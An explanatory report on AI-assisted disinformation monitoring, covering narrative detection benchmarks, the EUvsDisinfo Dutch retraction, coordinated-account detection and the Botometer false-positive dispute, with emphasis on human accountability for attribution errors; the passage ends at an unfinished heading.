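# Human oversight of AI-assisted disinformation monitoring: accountability, transparency and attribution errors

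## What disinformation monitoring is and where AI enters it

Disinformation monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of public online material, mostly posts, videos and articles, to find and describe deceptive influence campaigns. Governments, social media companies, AI developers, newsrooms and research groups all do it. They look for patterns across thousands of items because a single post seldom reveals a campaign. Language models now do much of the reading. These are AI systems trained on text that can classify, translate and summarise it. When they run as agents, they can also carry out an investigation in several steps.

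Disinformation, in EU usage since 2018, means false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads for money or to deliberately deceive the public. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does, for the benefit of whoever runs it. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by a NATO-affiliated centre and a Ukrainian government centre, uses nearly the same definition. An ordinary advertising campaign would fit it, but monitors are concerned with deceptive operations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines covert operations in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

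European officials prefer the term foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, describes it in *The threat landscape* as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. The definition does not mention falsehood. An earlier EEAS terminology paper (2021) includes among proxies those that a foreign actor covertly finances and controls, with no public link. The operators may therefore have hidden the connection that makes an activity foreign.

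Monitors can wrongly flag an innocent account, outlet or event as part of a campaign (a false positive) or miss a real part of one (a false negative). A rule loose enough to catch every fake account will usually flag some real people too. A missed campaign harms a whole audience a little, while a mistaken flag harms one person or outlet, who may never learn why they were flagged.

### Is it false, is it coordinated, and who is behind it?

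Public argument about disinformation tends to confuse whether a claim is false, whether the accounts spreading it are coordinated, and who is behind them. The first question depends on facts about the world. The second depends on whether the accounts act together more than chance or shared interest would explain. The third is about who bears responsibility. For example, a foreign government that uses fake accounts to push a genuine news story is running a coordinated, deceptive campaign with accurate content. An activist who invents a quotation and posts it under their own name has told a lie, but there is no coordination or hidden author to detect.

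Companies already treat whether content is false, whether it is coordinated and who is behind it as separate questions when they report removals. In January 2026, Google terminated 40 YouTube channels that shared Bengali content supporting the Bangladeshi government, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026). Google called the campaign coordinated but did not call the content false or name an operator. It linked another 147 channels terminated that month to China.

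The EEAS detected 540 FIMI incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, according to its disinformation website, EUvsDisinfo. *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, from the China-watching network CHOICE, notes that the remaining 65% had no named author but showed signs of coordination. The EEAS glossary defines an incident as an action that someone carries out "with the intent to deceive", so the EEAS judged intent in roughly 350 cases in which it could not identify the actor. That may be reasonable, since fake accounts are evidence of deceit whoever runs them, but it relies heavily on behavioural evidence.

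Detecting networks of fake accounts and checking factual claims are also different technical problems. Hive Mind's *Monitoring digital threats to information integrity with AI supported tools*, an article about the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, treats the detection of these networks as pattern recognition, which suits machine learning. Checking a factual claim requires evidence and a judgement about which sources to trust, and even a perfect automated fact-checker would not identify who runs an account.

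### Who monitors, and what they do with the findings

National units, such as France's VIGINUM, brief their own governments and sometimes publish. The EEAS often does both. Its account of its work in 2025 (EEAS, 2026) describes an internal hub that turns analysis into early warnings, and workshops for member-state analysts in the EU's Rapid Alert System. The EEAS also issued a technical report with VIGINUM and the British foreign ministry exposing African Initiative, a Russian news agency active in Africa. Sanctions are the most serious consequence it lists. That year, the EU added 13 listings for FIMI and war propaganda under one sanctions regime and widened another to cover the digital infrastructure that such campaigns use.

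Platforms can act without anyone's permission because they host the accounts, and they hold log-in and device data that outsiders never see. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a chapter on what the company calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, where "inauthentic" means deceptive about who is speaking or how many people are. One network that Meta removed had 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts run from Iran, whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), from the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement, reports that about 79,400 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Russia, Iran and China remain the three leading sources of the foreign networks that Meta takes down, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Other countries are also involved.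 Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 13 YouTube channels linked to Argentina and 110 linked to Chile, all taking sides in Colombia's presidential election.

AI laboratories are newer to disinformation monitoring. They can see a campaign while its operators are still drafting it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT while hiding behind a sham research centre and invented journalists. OpenAI banned the accounts. It also shares findings with other companies and with authorities, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

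Commercial firms sell monitoring. In *How Narrative Feed Turns Social Media Chaos Into Actionable Intelligence*, Blackbird.AI advertises a product that maps posts to narratives and ranks them by risk, adjusting the scoring to the customer's priorities. A narrative here is a simple story that many separate posts express, such as "NATO provoked the war". Such firms' findings go first to the clients who paid for them, and the people described may never hear of them.

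Newsrooms publicly accuse those they find running disinformation operations. *Rewriting reality* (2025), from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), recounts how the news site Rappler exposed the operation behind a large network of fake accounts posing as teachers, government employees and other working Filipinos. Journalists also ask platforms to act. Instagram removed 21 of the 23 accounts that Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, had found promoting a gambling website together. That network was commercial rather than political, but the route from newsroom to takedown is the same. Research and civil society groups also report accounts to platforms, write for policymakers and build tools for one another. The European Digital Media Observatory keeps a public repository, *Tools for Countering Disinformation*.

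### From collection to action

Most monitors go through similar steps, whatever action they take at the end. SimPPL, a nonprofit research group, offers journalists a tool called Arbiter that covers the early steps. It is one of several attempts to replace CrowdTangle, which reporters used to follow posts across Facebook and Instagram until Meta closed it in August 2024. According to GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026), Arbiter's users include Deutsche Welle, Rappler and the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado, and people from more than 100 organisations have registered.

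Monitoring begins with data collection. Arbiter's agents pull posts from eight or nine platforms, including Facebook, X, TikTok and 4chan. The data come from the platforms' official interfaces, academic archives and companies that scrape websites. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies SimPPL with data and has an interest in the product looking good, says the posts Arbiter indexes receive 100 billion views a month. Access is the weak point, because no later step can recover what the platforms withhold. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Can Arbiter replace CrowdTangle for newsrooms?*, reports that SimPPL went through months of review to get access, still faces limits on how much data it may request, and has lawyers examining its other sources.

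Filtering comes next. A journalist types a question, and Arbiter extracts its key terms and keeps the posts that match. Maldita.es similarly uses language models in a European project to sort thousands of claims from short videos into five topics: health, conflict, the European Union, migration and climate. Filtering leaves a smaller, labelled set of posts for the next step. It also produces false negatives, which are hard to notice because nobody checks the posts it discards.

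Many campaigns cross languages, so the next step is translation. General-purpose language models can translate posts, and they can also classify them directly in the original language. An analyst who does not read that language then depends on the model for tone as well as meaning. The model is most likely to misread sarcasm, slang and quotation. A careful unit passes on the original text with the translation.

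Once posts are in a form that software can compare, the software can group them by meaning. Arbiter splits thousands of posts on a subject into sub-narratives, extracts the claims in each and shows which accounts make them. The saving in labour is easiest to see in grouping. During the floods that killed 238 people in Spain in 2024, Maldita.es received 13,000 fact-check requests in seven days, four times the usual number. Its software grouped them into a few stories, including the story that elites had planned the disaster.

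Arbiter adds a fact-check at this point. For each group of claims, it picks keywords, searches a stored copy of English Wikipedia, fetches the current version of any matching article and compares the claims with it. Hive Mind warns against using language models as fact-checkers because they invent things fluently. This warning applies most to models that answer from memory, and Arbiter at least gives the journalist an article to read. But English Wikipedia will often have no article on a dispute in a provincial town or in a language with few English-speaking editors.

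The next task is to detect coordination. Software compares accounts for signs such as simultaneous posting or repeated sharing of the same links, and draws the connections as a network. It produces a list of accounts, often with a score for each. Arbiter shows which accounts drive a particular angle. This is a useful lead but doesn't establish coordination, since a popular account can drive a story without coordinating with anyone.

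Attribution, the claim about who is responsible, draws on technical traces, patterns of behaviour and political context. Software such as the open-source platform OpenCTI helps to organise the search by storing actors, channels, techniques and narratives as linked records and displaying them as a graph. Smith and colleagues explain that the hard part is telling the originator of a campaign from others who spread the same or similar material. OpenAI faced this problem when an account in one operation posted images that fake accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared. It judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from outside the monitoring pipeline, as when Rappler relied on internal documents.

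This step should produce a claim with a stated degree of confidence. Language models can turn the claim and its supporting material into a draft report within minutes, and the person who edits the draft has to make sure that "possibly connected to" has not become "run by". An editor then publishes the findings, a platform's staff close accounts, or a government adds a name to a sanctions list.

A trial of Arbiter in Mongolia illustrates what the early steps can deliver. Duuya Baatar, co-founder of the organisation that runs the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, asked it about a Supreme Court ruling that had struck down a law against spreading "false information". Arbiter found several small Facebook accounts suggesting that lawmakers might use libel and defamation provisions instead. Baatar dismissed the idea, but weeks later parliament announced a working group on those issues. She told Nieman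 Lab, which covers the news industry, that the episode had raised her confidence in the tool. One correct result is weak evidence of accuracy, and the case is more interesting as an example of how easily a false positive could arise. A hurried analyst could have mistaken these accounts for the start of an influence operation, which often looks roughly like this, with several small accounts pushing the same unconfirmed story. But the story had some truth to it, and no coordination between the accounts has been reported.

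### Why the machines are needed and why they are not enough

The case for automation is strong. The EEAS counted 10,500 channels and websites behind the 540 incidents it documented, and no team of analysts can read thousands of posts an hour. Hive Mind argues that hiring more analysts would not be enough, which seems right.

After an accusation, a person can lose an account, a company its customers or an official a career, and those accused may fight back. Smith and colleagues expect organisations with ties to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge removals and regulatory decisions in court, where someone will have to explain the evidence. The EEAS presents its findings as its authors' judgements, open to revision. Software can produce a list of suspects, but it cannot answer questions about the list or be held accountable for errors.

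Putting a person at the end of the pipeline does not by itself solve this. By then, ten thousand posts may have been reduced to one paragraph and a diagram, and each step has passed on its result more reliably than the uncertainty in that result. Whoever signs the report is accountable for choices about filtering, translation and grouping that they did not make and may not be able to see.

Those choices affect people. The sham research centre in OpenAI's October report had recruited staff in Latin America, and much of what it published was apparently their original work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes the company's conclusion that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". A program that flagged everyone who wrote for the centre would have correctly identified the centre as a sham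 but wrongly implicated these employees. OpenAI made the distinction publicly and under its own name, so anyone who disagrees with it knows whom to ask.

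## Tracking narratives: what a text can show about its source

Monitors often begin with a narrative because a story is easier to see than the people behind it. In *SemEval 2025 Task 10*, the report on a public competition for language software, Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) count a story as a narrative, whether stated or implied, if it recurs and promotes a particular view of a news topic. The topic itself is neutral. In *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging*, Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann (2026) give the example of a tax cut, which one writer presents as more money in people's pockets and another as a giveaway to the rich.

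A factual claim is narrower than a narrative and can be checked. A campaign is something people organise. Smith and colleagues describe a case that contains all of these. In September 2023, a woman posing as a former Cartier intern said in a video that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million at the shop. The topic was corruption in Ukraine. The claim was that Zelenska had made the purchase. It was false, and the woman was a student from St Petersburg with no ties to Cartier. The narrative was that Ukraine's leaders squander Western aid, and many people who never saw the video believe some version of it. The campaign was the work of whoever made the video and arranged its spread.

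### How software follows a story

Software first turns each post into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents its meaning. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the posts have little in common. "Kyiv's generals are selling our weapons" and "rifles sent to Ukraine end up on the black market" share few words but should score high.

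A clustering program then groups posts that lie close together, and someone has to set how close they must be. A loose setting merges complaints about one minister with complaints about the whole government, while a strict setting splits a single story into dozens.

A post that repeats a story and a post that debunks it use many of the same words, so clustering often groups them together. Monitors therefore use a language model to extract the claims from each post and label whether its author endorses the story, rejects it, quotes someone else or makes fun of it.

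To follow the story over time, the software averages the vectors in a cluster, adds new posts that fall near the average and counts them by day. Multilingual models place translations near one another, so a Polish post can join a cluster that began with Russian posts. Stories change as they spread, and the average shifts with them, so after a few months a cluster may include posts that the software would not have grouped with the first ones.

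Grouping posts by theme saves a great deal of reading. Smith and colleagues describe how Ukrainian analysts used a commercial AI platform and their own checks to reduce more than 130,000 posts about corruption to 86 "incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme.

### How accurate the labels are

In much of the recent testing, researchers give the software a fixed list of narratives and have it identify which ones a text expresses. Piskorski and colleagues collected about 2,400 news articles on climate change and the war in Ukraine, in five languages. Two people labelled each article, and a curator decided the final labels. The competing systems then had to match the human labels on articles they had not seen.

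The score, F1, combines precision (P, the share of the system's labels that are correct) and recall (R, the share of the correct labels that the system finds) as 2PR/(P + R). If an article expresses three narratives and a system proposes two, of which one is correct, the system scores 0.4. The best English system averaged 0.438.

Another part of the competition is similar to stance labelling. Systems had to classify how an article portrayed each person, country or institution, using 22 roles such as "victim", "tyrant" and "peacemaker". The table gives the best result in each language and the level of human agreement on the narrative labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

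| Language | Best narrative score (F1) | Roles exactly right | Human agreement on narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.438 | 41% | 0.388 |
| Russian | 0.518 | 57% | 0.415 |
| Portuguese | 0.480 | 59% | 0.385 |
| Bulgarian | 0.460 | 52% | 0.642 |
| Hindi | 0.535 | 47% | 0.379 |

These systems did far better than random guessing, which scored about 0.01 on narratives. English has the lowest score in both tests, but the articles differed between languages, so the scores do not show that the software handles Hindi better than English. For a monitoring unit, the more useful finding is that a system can do well in one language and badly in another. The system that came first in Hindi scored 0.033 in Russian, and the one that came first in English fell to 0.321 in Hindi. Bulgarian is the only fairly small language of the five, and its results are weak evidence of how well the systems would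 perform in Georgian or Mongolian.

Neither this competition nor the study by Fraile-Hernández and colleagues scored claim extraction separately. The closest measure comes from a task in which systems explained why an article carried its main narrative. The best English explanations scored 0.75 for similarity to human ones, compared with 0.67 for those from a small off-the-shelf model. An explanation can score high on similarity and still attribute a claim to the wrong person.

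Fraile-Hernández and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 and 2025 without worked examples. On tweets from Chinese, Russian, EU and American diplomats, their best set-up scored 0.62 in English and 0.65 in Spanish, while the smallest model scored about 0.34. Descriptions of each narrative written by people raised scores slightly, but those written by language models usually lowered them. One model's description of a narrative about the EU's role in the world also covered the pandemic, human rights and cultural heritage. A monitor that lets a model write its definitions may therefore flag more people than intended.

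Today's models are stronger and would probably score higher, but they cannot remove the disagreement among people. Human agreement across the five languages was 0.462, below the usual recommended minimum of 0.667. In the diplomats' tweets, annotators decided that an EU official's note about a morning of coronavirus meetings presented the EU as an "avant-garde political actor". Only one of 160 model runs produced the same label, but leaving it out also seems reasonable.

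Piskorski and colleagues acknowledge that their list of labels reflects what interests media analysts in Western institutions. It includes "Praise of Russia" and "Overpraising the West", but also "Criticism of climate policies". Such criticism is a normal part of politics in any democracy, so a system could apply that label perfectly and find only people who oppose a carbon tax.

### The narrative-overlap fallacy

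Monitors usually want to know about people, but even perfect labels would describe only texts. The most harmful inference is that an article belongs to a hostile state's campaign because it expresses a narrative that the state promotes. This does not follow, because other people may promote the same narrative. Few analysts would accept the argument if it were spelled out. It goes unnoticed because a phrase such as "pro-Kremlin narrative" describes a text's content but sounds like a description of its origin.

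Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 10,000 posts about Ukrainian corruption come from a Russian campaign, and that 90% of those 200 call the whole government corrupt, compared with 20% of the other 9,800. Then 180 campaign posts and 1,960 others express this narrative, so a post that expresses it has about an 8% chance of belonging to the campaign. The narrative is evidence of the source, since it raises the chance from 2%, but an analyst who attributed every such post to the campaign would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

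The other 1,960 posts have ordinary explanations. Many narratives start domestically, and Smith and colleagues note that corruption was already a top concern for Ukrainians when the Russian campaign took it up. EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's website, classifies claims that the US stages coups against left-wing Latin American leaders as a "recurrent disinformation narrative". Those particular claims may well be baseless, but the CIA did organise the overthrow of Guatemala's president in 1954, so a Guatemalan could suspect it of trying again without any Russian influence.

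Two writers may also be reacting to the same event. A local newspaper and a Russian state channel can both cover a procurement scandal on the same morning without either copying the other.

State media sometimes copy a local writer. In a hypothetical case, a blogger in Kharkiv writes on Monday that officials got rich from an army food contract while soldiers went hungry. The post fits "Elites profit while ordinary soldiers suffer", one of seven recurring pro-Kremlin narratives that Smith and colleagues list. On Thursday a Russian state outlet repeats the story, and hundreds of channels pick it up. By Friday the software shows one large, mostly Russian cluster that includes the blogger, even though the blogger has done nothing since Monday.

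Sorting the posts by time helps, but it cannot establish that the blogger acted independently, because campaigns do plant stories with apparently independent people, as the Cartier video shows. To connect the blogger to the campaign, an analyst needs evidence about the blogger, such as a payment, instructions or signs that someone else controls the account. Smith and colleagues describe a similar link, in which eleven accounts posted 19 near-identical comments under Ukrainian news pages, using wording that matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The matching wording is evidence of a link because people seldom write the same sentences independently, even though they often reach the same opinion. Without evidence linking the blogger to the campaign, the accurate finding is that a Russian outlet amplified a Ukrainian blogger's story.

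Evidence about the publisher can also support an attribution. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) traces an unsupported story about a call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister to more than twenty websites. The sites already had links to the Pravda Network, which spreads large amounts of pro-Kremlin material in the EU, so the attribution did not depend on the story's subject.

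A definition can also assume the conclusion it is later used to support. In the corruption study, analysts defined pro-Kremlin narratives as those "consonant with the central line of Kremlin propaganda" and used them to help select incidents. Smith and colleagues later counted the match with Russian state messaging as high-confidence evidence of Russian involvement. Because that match had helped determine which incidents were selected, it would be very little evidence on its own. The conclusion may still be right, since the researchers also had the templates and the timing of posts, and they insist that no single line of evidence is enough.

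### The Dutch articles on EUvsDisinfo

People made this mistake before they used language models to read articles. By early 2018, EUvsDisinfo had a public database of more than 3,500 "disinformation cases". Volunteers and non-governmental groups sent in articles, and an EU team reviewed them. The entries included pieces from the regional newspaper De Gelderlander, the sarcastic right-leaning blog GeenStijl and the news site The Post Online, all under the label "disinforming outlet".

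Poynter (2018) quotes the database's reasons for listing articles from three outlets. De Gelderlander reported a press conference at which the manufacturer of the Buk missile blamed Ukraine for shooting down flight MH17, a claim that international investigators rejected. The article was listed because it "uncritically reports the disinformation". GeenStijl mocked a speech by Ukraine's president and linked to its sources, but was listed for giving "no supporting facts". The Post Online covered a debate whose speakers criticised Ukraine, and its article was listed because it seemed "aimed only at worsening the image of Ukraine".

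The reviewers had treated quotation and sarcasm as endorsement, but they had also followed their own rule. According to European Interest, the site covered material "originating and/or in line with identified pro-Kremlin disinformation messaging". The words "in line with" meant that narrative overlap was enough for a listing. Reviewers had little else to guide them. When Alemanno, Brogi and colleagues (2018) requested the unit's documents on how it defined disinformation, the EU's diplomatic service replied that none existed.

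After a complaint from GeenStijl, the unit changed its label on 2 February to "outlet where the disinformation appeared". The publishers sued anyway, demanding a correction and €20,000 for each day the accusations stayed online. In early March the Dutch parliament called for the site's abolition, and DutchNews (2018) reported that the interior minister, who had supported the site, backed down. On 8 March, six days before the planned hearing, the unit announced that it had "wrongly included" the three articles. *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (Schenk, 2018) reprints the notice. The publishers then withdrew the suit, so no court ruled on the listings. The EU bodies had disputed the Amsterdam court's jurisdiction.

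Promote Ukraine, the group that had submitted the articles, conceded two mistakes in a defence published by Euromaidan Press (2018). It put these at 0.05% of about 4,000 cases and pointed out that the articles dated from 2015 and 2016, when the unit was new. That percentage assumes that every unchallenged entry was correct. Breemen and Breemen (2018), in *KwartaalSignaal 147*, a Dutch legal review, counted five Dutch entries, all from the same group, and found four unjustified. The Dutch entries were not a random sample, so four in five is no better as an estimate for the whole database, and the true error rate is unknown.

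EUvsDisinfo has since become more careful about what a listing means. Its *Figure of the Week* (2020) explains that an entry does not necessarily imply that an outlet has Kremlin links or meant to deceive. This caveat is right but easily lost when others reuse the data. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2024), in *EUvsDisinfo*, turned the database into a dataset for automatically detecting pro-Kremlin disinformation. Software trained on such data can learn the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgements.

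The overlap problem has since arisen in the debate about disinformation policy. Jurjens and van den Brink (2018), in *The problems with EU measures against fake news*, argued that the EU was making itself an "arbiter of truth" and threatening free speech. They were the Dutch publishers' lawyers, so they had an obvious reason of their own to argue this. In 2026 the researcher Jakub Kalensky told the Kyiv Independent that the US administration was echoing Russia's narrative that the EU's online rules are an attack on free speech, which he called a "major success for Russia". Russian outlets do promote that narrative, but American politicians have their own free-speech tradition and large technology companies to defend. Calling their position "echoing" assumes that they got the idea from Russia.

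### The case for early warning

Defenders of narrative tracking reply that they can use it without accusing anyone. European-Security's *17 000*, which reprints an EUvsDisinfo text, presents the database as a way to show how disinformation "develops, travels, mutates". Smith and colleagues propose monitoring sensitive themes continuously and opening a full investigation when there is a sudden spike or a rapid jump between platforms. If monitors wait for proof of authorship, they could end up answering a false story about a vaccine or a polling station after it has already caused harm.

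A good argument for tracking stories is that a health ministry can correct a false rumour without knowing who started it, and a mistaken alert takes up about an hour of an analyst's time. Fact-checkers already work this way. According to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, the British organisation Full Fact uses AI to screen about 350,000 sentences a day and passes possible falsehoods to people for review.

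The argument is weaker when the alert lists accounts. An alert that Romanian posts of a story have tripled since Tuesday requires only a count of posts. Naming the people who posted it encourages readers to treat them as suspects, and some of them will be in the same position as the Kharkiv blogger. A unit that wants early warning can leave the names out until it has evidence about the accounts themselves.

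## How coordinated accounts are detected, and why ordinary users are flagged

Evidence about accounts usually starts with what each one posted or shared, and when. Software can compare thousands of accounts in the time an analyst needs to read the history of one. The comparison can reveal coordination. Coordination, automation and inauthenticity can each occur without the others, but readers often take evidence of coordination as proof of the other two.

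Members of a fan club are coordinating when they agree to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock under their own names, but they deceive nobody and type their own posts. A weather bot that publishes a forecast every hour is automated, meaning software does the posting, but it works alone and openly. First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'* mentions earthquake warnings as another useful job for bots. A man is inauthentic when he poses as a retired nurse to give his opinions about a hospital more weight, even though he acts alone and doesn't use software to post.

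Even when accounts coordinate and deceive, they are not necessarily doing harm. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) cite Arab Spring protesters who organised online while hiding their identities from the authorities. They also cite teenagers who reserved places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa in June 2020 and later cancelled, leaving embarrassing rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users.

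### From shared posts to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of the method most researchers use. The analyst chooses a behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common, such as retweeting the same obscure posts, and records it for every account. The analyst then excludes accounts with very little activity, because two people who have each shared only one post can match by chance.

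Each account then becomes a list of numbers, one for every post in the collection, with a zero for each post the account did not share. Rare posts get more weight than popular ones. Under a common weighting formula, a post shared by 5,000 of 10,000 accounts has a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or about 0.7, while a post shared by only ten has a weight of about 6.9.

The software next computes a similarity for every pair of accounts, *u* and *v*. This is the same cosine measure that groups texts by meaning, applied here to behaviour:

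sim(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ*u*ᵢ² × √Σ*v*ᵢ²)

Without the weights, two accounts that each shared ten posts, eight of them the same, score 8/10, or 0.8. If the second account had shared 40 posts, the same eight matches would give 8/√(10 × 40), or 0.4. Many methods count a match only when both accounts act within a set time. Mannocci and colleagues list time windows from one second to a week. They note that this choice can change the results considerably and that there are few guidelines for it.

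Finally, the software links the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and extracts clusters of linked accounts. Pacheco and colleagues applied this to tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns had targeted. They kept the strongest 0.5% of links among 11,669 accounts and found two main groups, one that retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that retweeted messages against them. The method found both because it measures similarity, which cannot distinguish a campaign from a group of committed supporters.

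Another of their clusters shows how ordinary users can be flagged. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, 404 accounts posted identical sequences of hashtags. All were using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The software correctly detected that the posts were not independent. But people who install an app to support gun control are not obviously deceiving anyone, and a monitor who saw only the cluster diagram could easily have mistaken them for a bot network. Share buttons on news websites cause a similar problem, because everyone who presses one may post the same sentence.

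### Fifty million chances to be wrong

A collection of *n* accounts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 accounts make 49,995,000 pairs. If only one pair in 100,000 exceeded the threshold by chance, there would be about 500 false links. If those links were scattered at random, they would involve about 950 accounts, almost a tenth of the total. Doubling the number of accounts to 20,000 would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, producing about 2,000 false links.

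A higher threshold removes false links but also misses more careful campaigns. Some researchers instead keep a fixed share of the strongest links, as in the White Helmets study. However, keeping the strongest 0.5% selects links from any collection, even one that contains no campaign.

Chance links are fairly easy to filter out, since most of them join two accounts that have no other links, and an analyst can discard very small clusters. Links that come from shared interests are harder to filter out. Members of a fan club resemble one another, so they form the kind of large, dense cluster that survives the filter. The ordinary users most at risk of being flagged are therefore the enthusiastic and well-organised ones.

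The method needs a good estimate of how similar unconnected people would look, which statisticians call a null model. Pacheco and colleagues propose repeatedly shuffling the record of who shared what and checking how often the shuffled data produce links as strong as the real ones. This would identify links that chance can explain, but it would not by itself remove the fan club, because fans share the same posts far more often than shuffled data would predict. Mannocci and colleagues report that the field still lacks well-defined null models.

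### A good detector and a bad list

The same difficulty arises when software judges accounts one at a time. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 belong to an influence operation, a base rate of 0.5%. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Correct flags: 90% of 5,000 = 4,500
- False flags: 2% of 995,000 = 19,900
- Precision: 4,500 / (4,500 + 19,900) ≈ 18%

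More than four in five of the flagged accounts are innocent, even though the detector correctly leaves 98% of innocent accounts unflagged. A reviewer who had time to examine 24,400 accounts might clear many of the innocent ones.

In a test with equal numbers of guilty and innocent accounts, the same detector would have a precision of about 98%. Its developers could report that figure honestly, but a monitoring unit that relied on it would greatly overestimate the share of guilty accounts on its own list. To reach 90% precision on the whole platform while still catching 4,500 accounts, the detector could make only 500 false flags, a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

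### The dispute over Botometer

Researchers argued about this problem for a long time, mostly over Botometer, a tool that a team at Indiana University first released in 2014. It gave Twitter accounts a score between 0 and 1 based on more than 1,000 features. Social scientists used it widely, and many counted every account above a chosen cut-off as a bot, although Botometer's website advised against this.

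Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. About half the sample were chosen as easy cases, with 1,018 members of the US Congress and the German parliament and 955 bots, many of them self-declared. The rest were accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled as people or bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the data so that 15% of accounts were bots, the developers' estimate for Twitter.

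At a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, only 59% of the accounts the tool flagged were bots, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts in the sample all belonged to German politicians, only 24% of flagged accounts were bots. Over three months, 7% of the German politicians scored above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another, so whether a study classified them as bots could depend on the day it collected their scores.

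Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the accounts of all 27 politicians who had scored above the cut-off and found automation in one, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had the better evidence on this point, though they acknowledged that a newer version of Botometer performed better overall.

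Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went further and argued that using such a tool to count bots is circular. An ideal classifier calls an account with features *x* a bot only when

p(bot) × p(*x* | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(*x* | human)

Here p(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. The classifier needs a value for this share to classify an account, and moving the cut-off has the same effect as changing that value. But the share of bots is what the researcher is trying to measure. Someone who expects many bots will choose a low cut-off and find many. This is not a problem if bots and people look so different that the assumed share hardly matters, but Botometer's scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

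Their manual checks were even more damaging. In May 2019 they repeated the study of German party followers, which had found that 9.9% were bots. With the same cut-off they got 52%, or 270,572 accounts. They examined 109 of these, spaced evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet. Six had tweeted from a mobile game, which may have looked like automation.

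They also obtained the list of about 198,000 "bots" from a study of tweets about vaccines, and checked 121 of the accounts. People ran 116 of them, with no sign of automation. The other five were harmless, and one of these was a feed of Dutch research jobs. The supposed bots included a paediatrician in California, a former World Health Organization director and at least two people who had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The appeal contained the word "vaccinations". The study had only counted these people in its statistics, but other investigators have wrongly accused some people in public.

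Gallwitz and Kreil found strong evidence that the two studies had mostly counted people, but they went too far in concluding that the best estimate of the number of bots following German parties was zero. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 2.7%, or more than 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also had only public information, and a well-run fake account might pass such an inspection.

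In a 2022 paper quoted in the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), Botometer's developers described the tool as "extensively validated in the field" and cited studies that had used it. Wide use does not validate a tool, particularly if few researchers check its results. The developers later moved closer to their critics. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) accept that detectors still have trouble with accounts unlike those they were trained on, and advise researchers to label some accounts from the setting they are studying, much as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had recommended. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise fallacious arguments by both defenders and opponents of the field.

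Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2025) note in *Unmasking Social Bots* that bot detectors often disagree about the same account and don't indicate how reliable their answers are. Whether an account is automated is also a poor guide to whether it is coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues had Botometer scores for three of their case studies, and in two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

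### Detection from changes in behaviour

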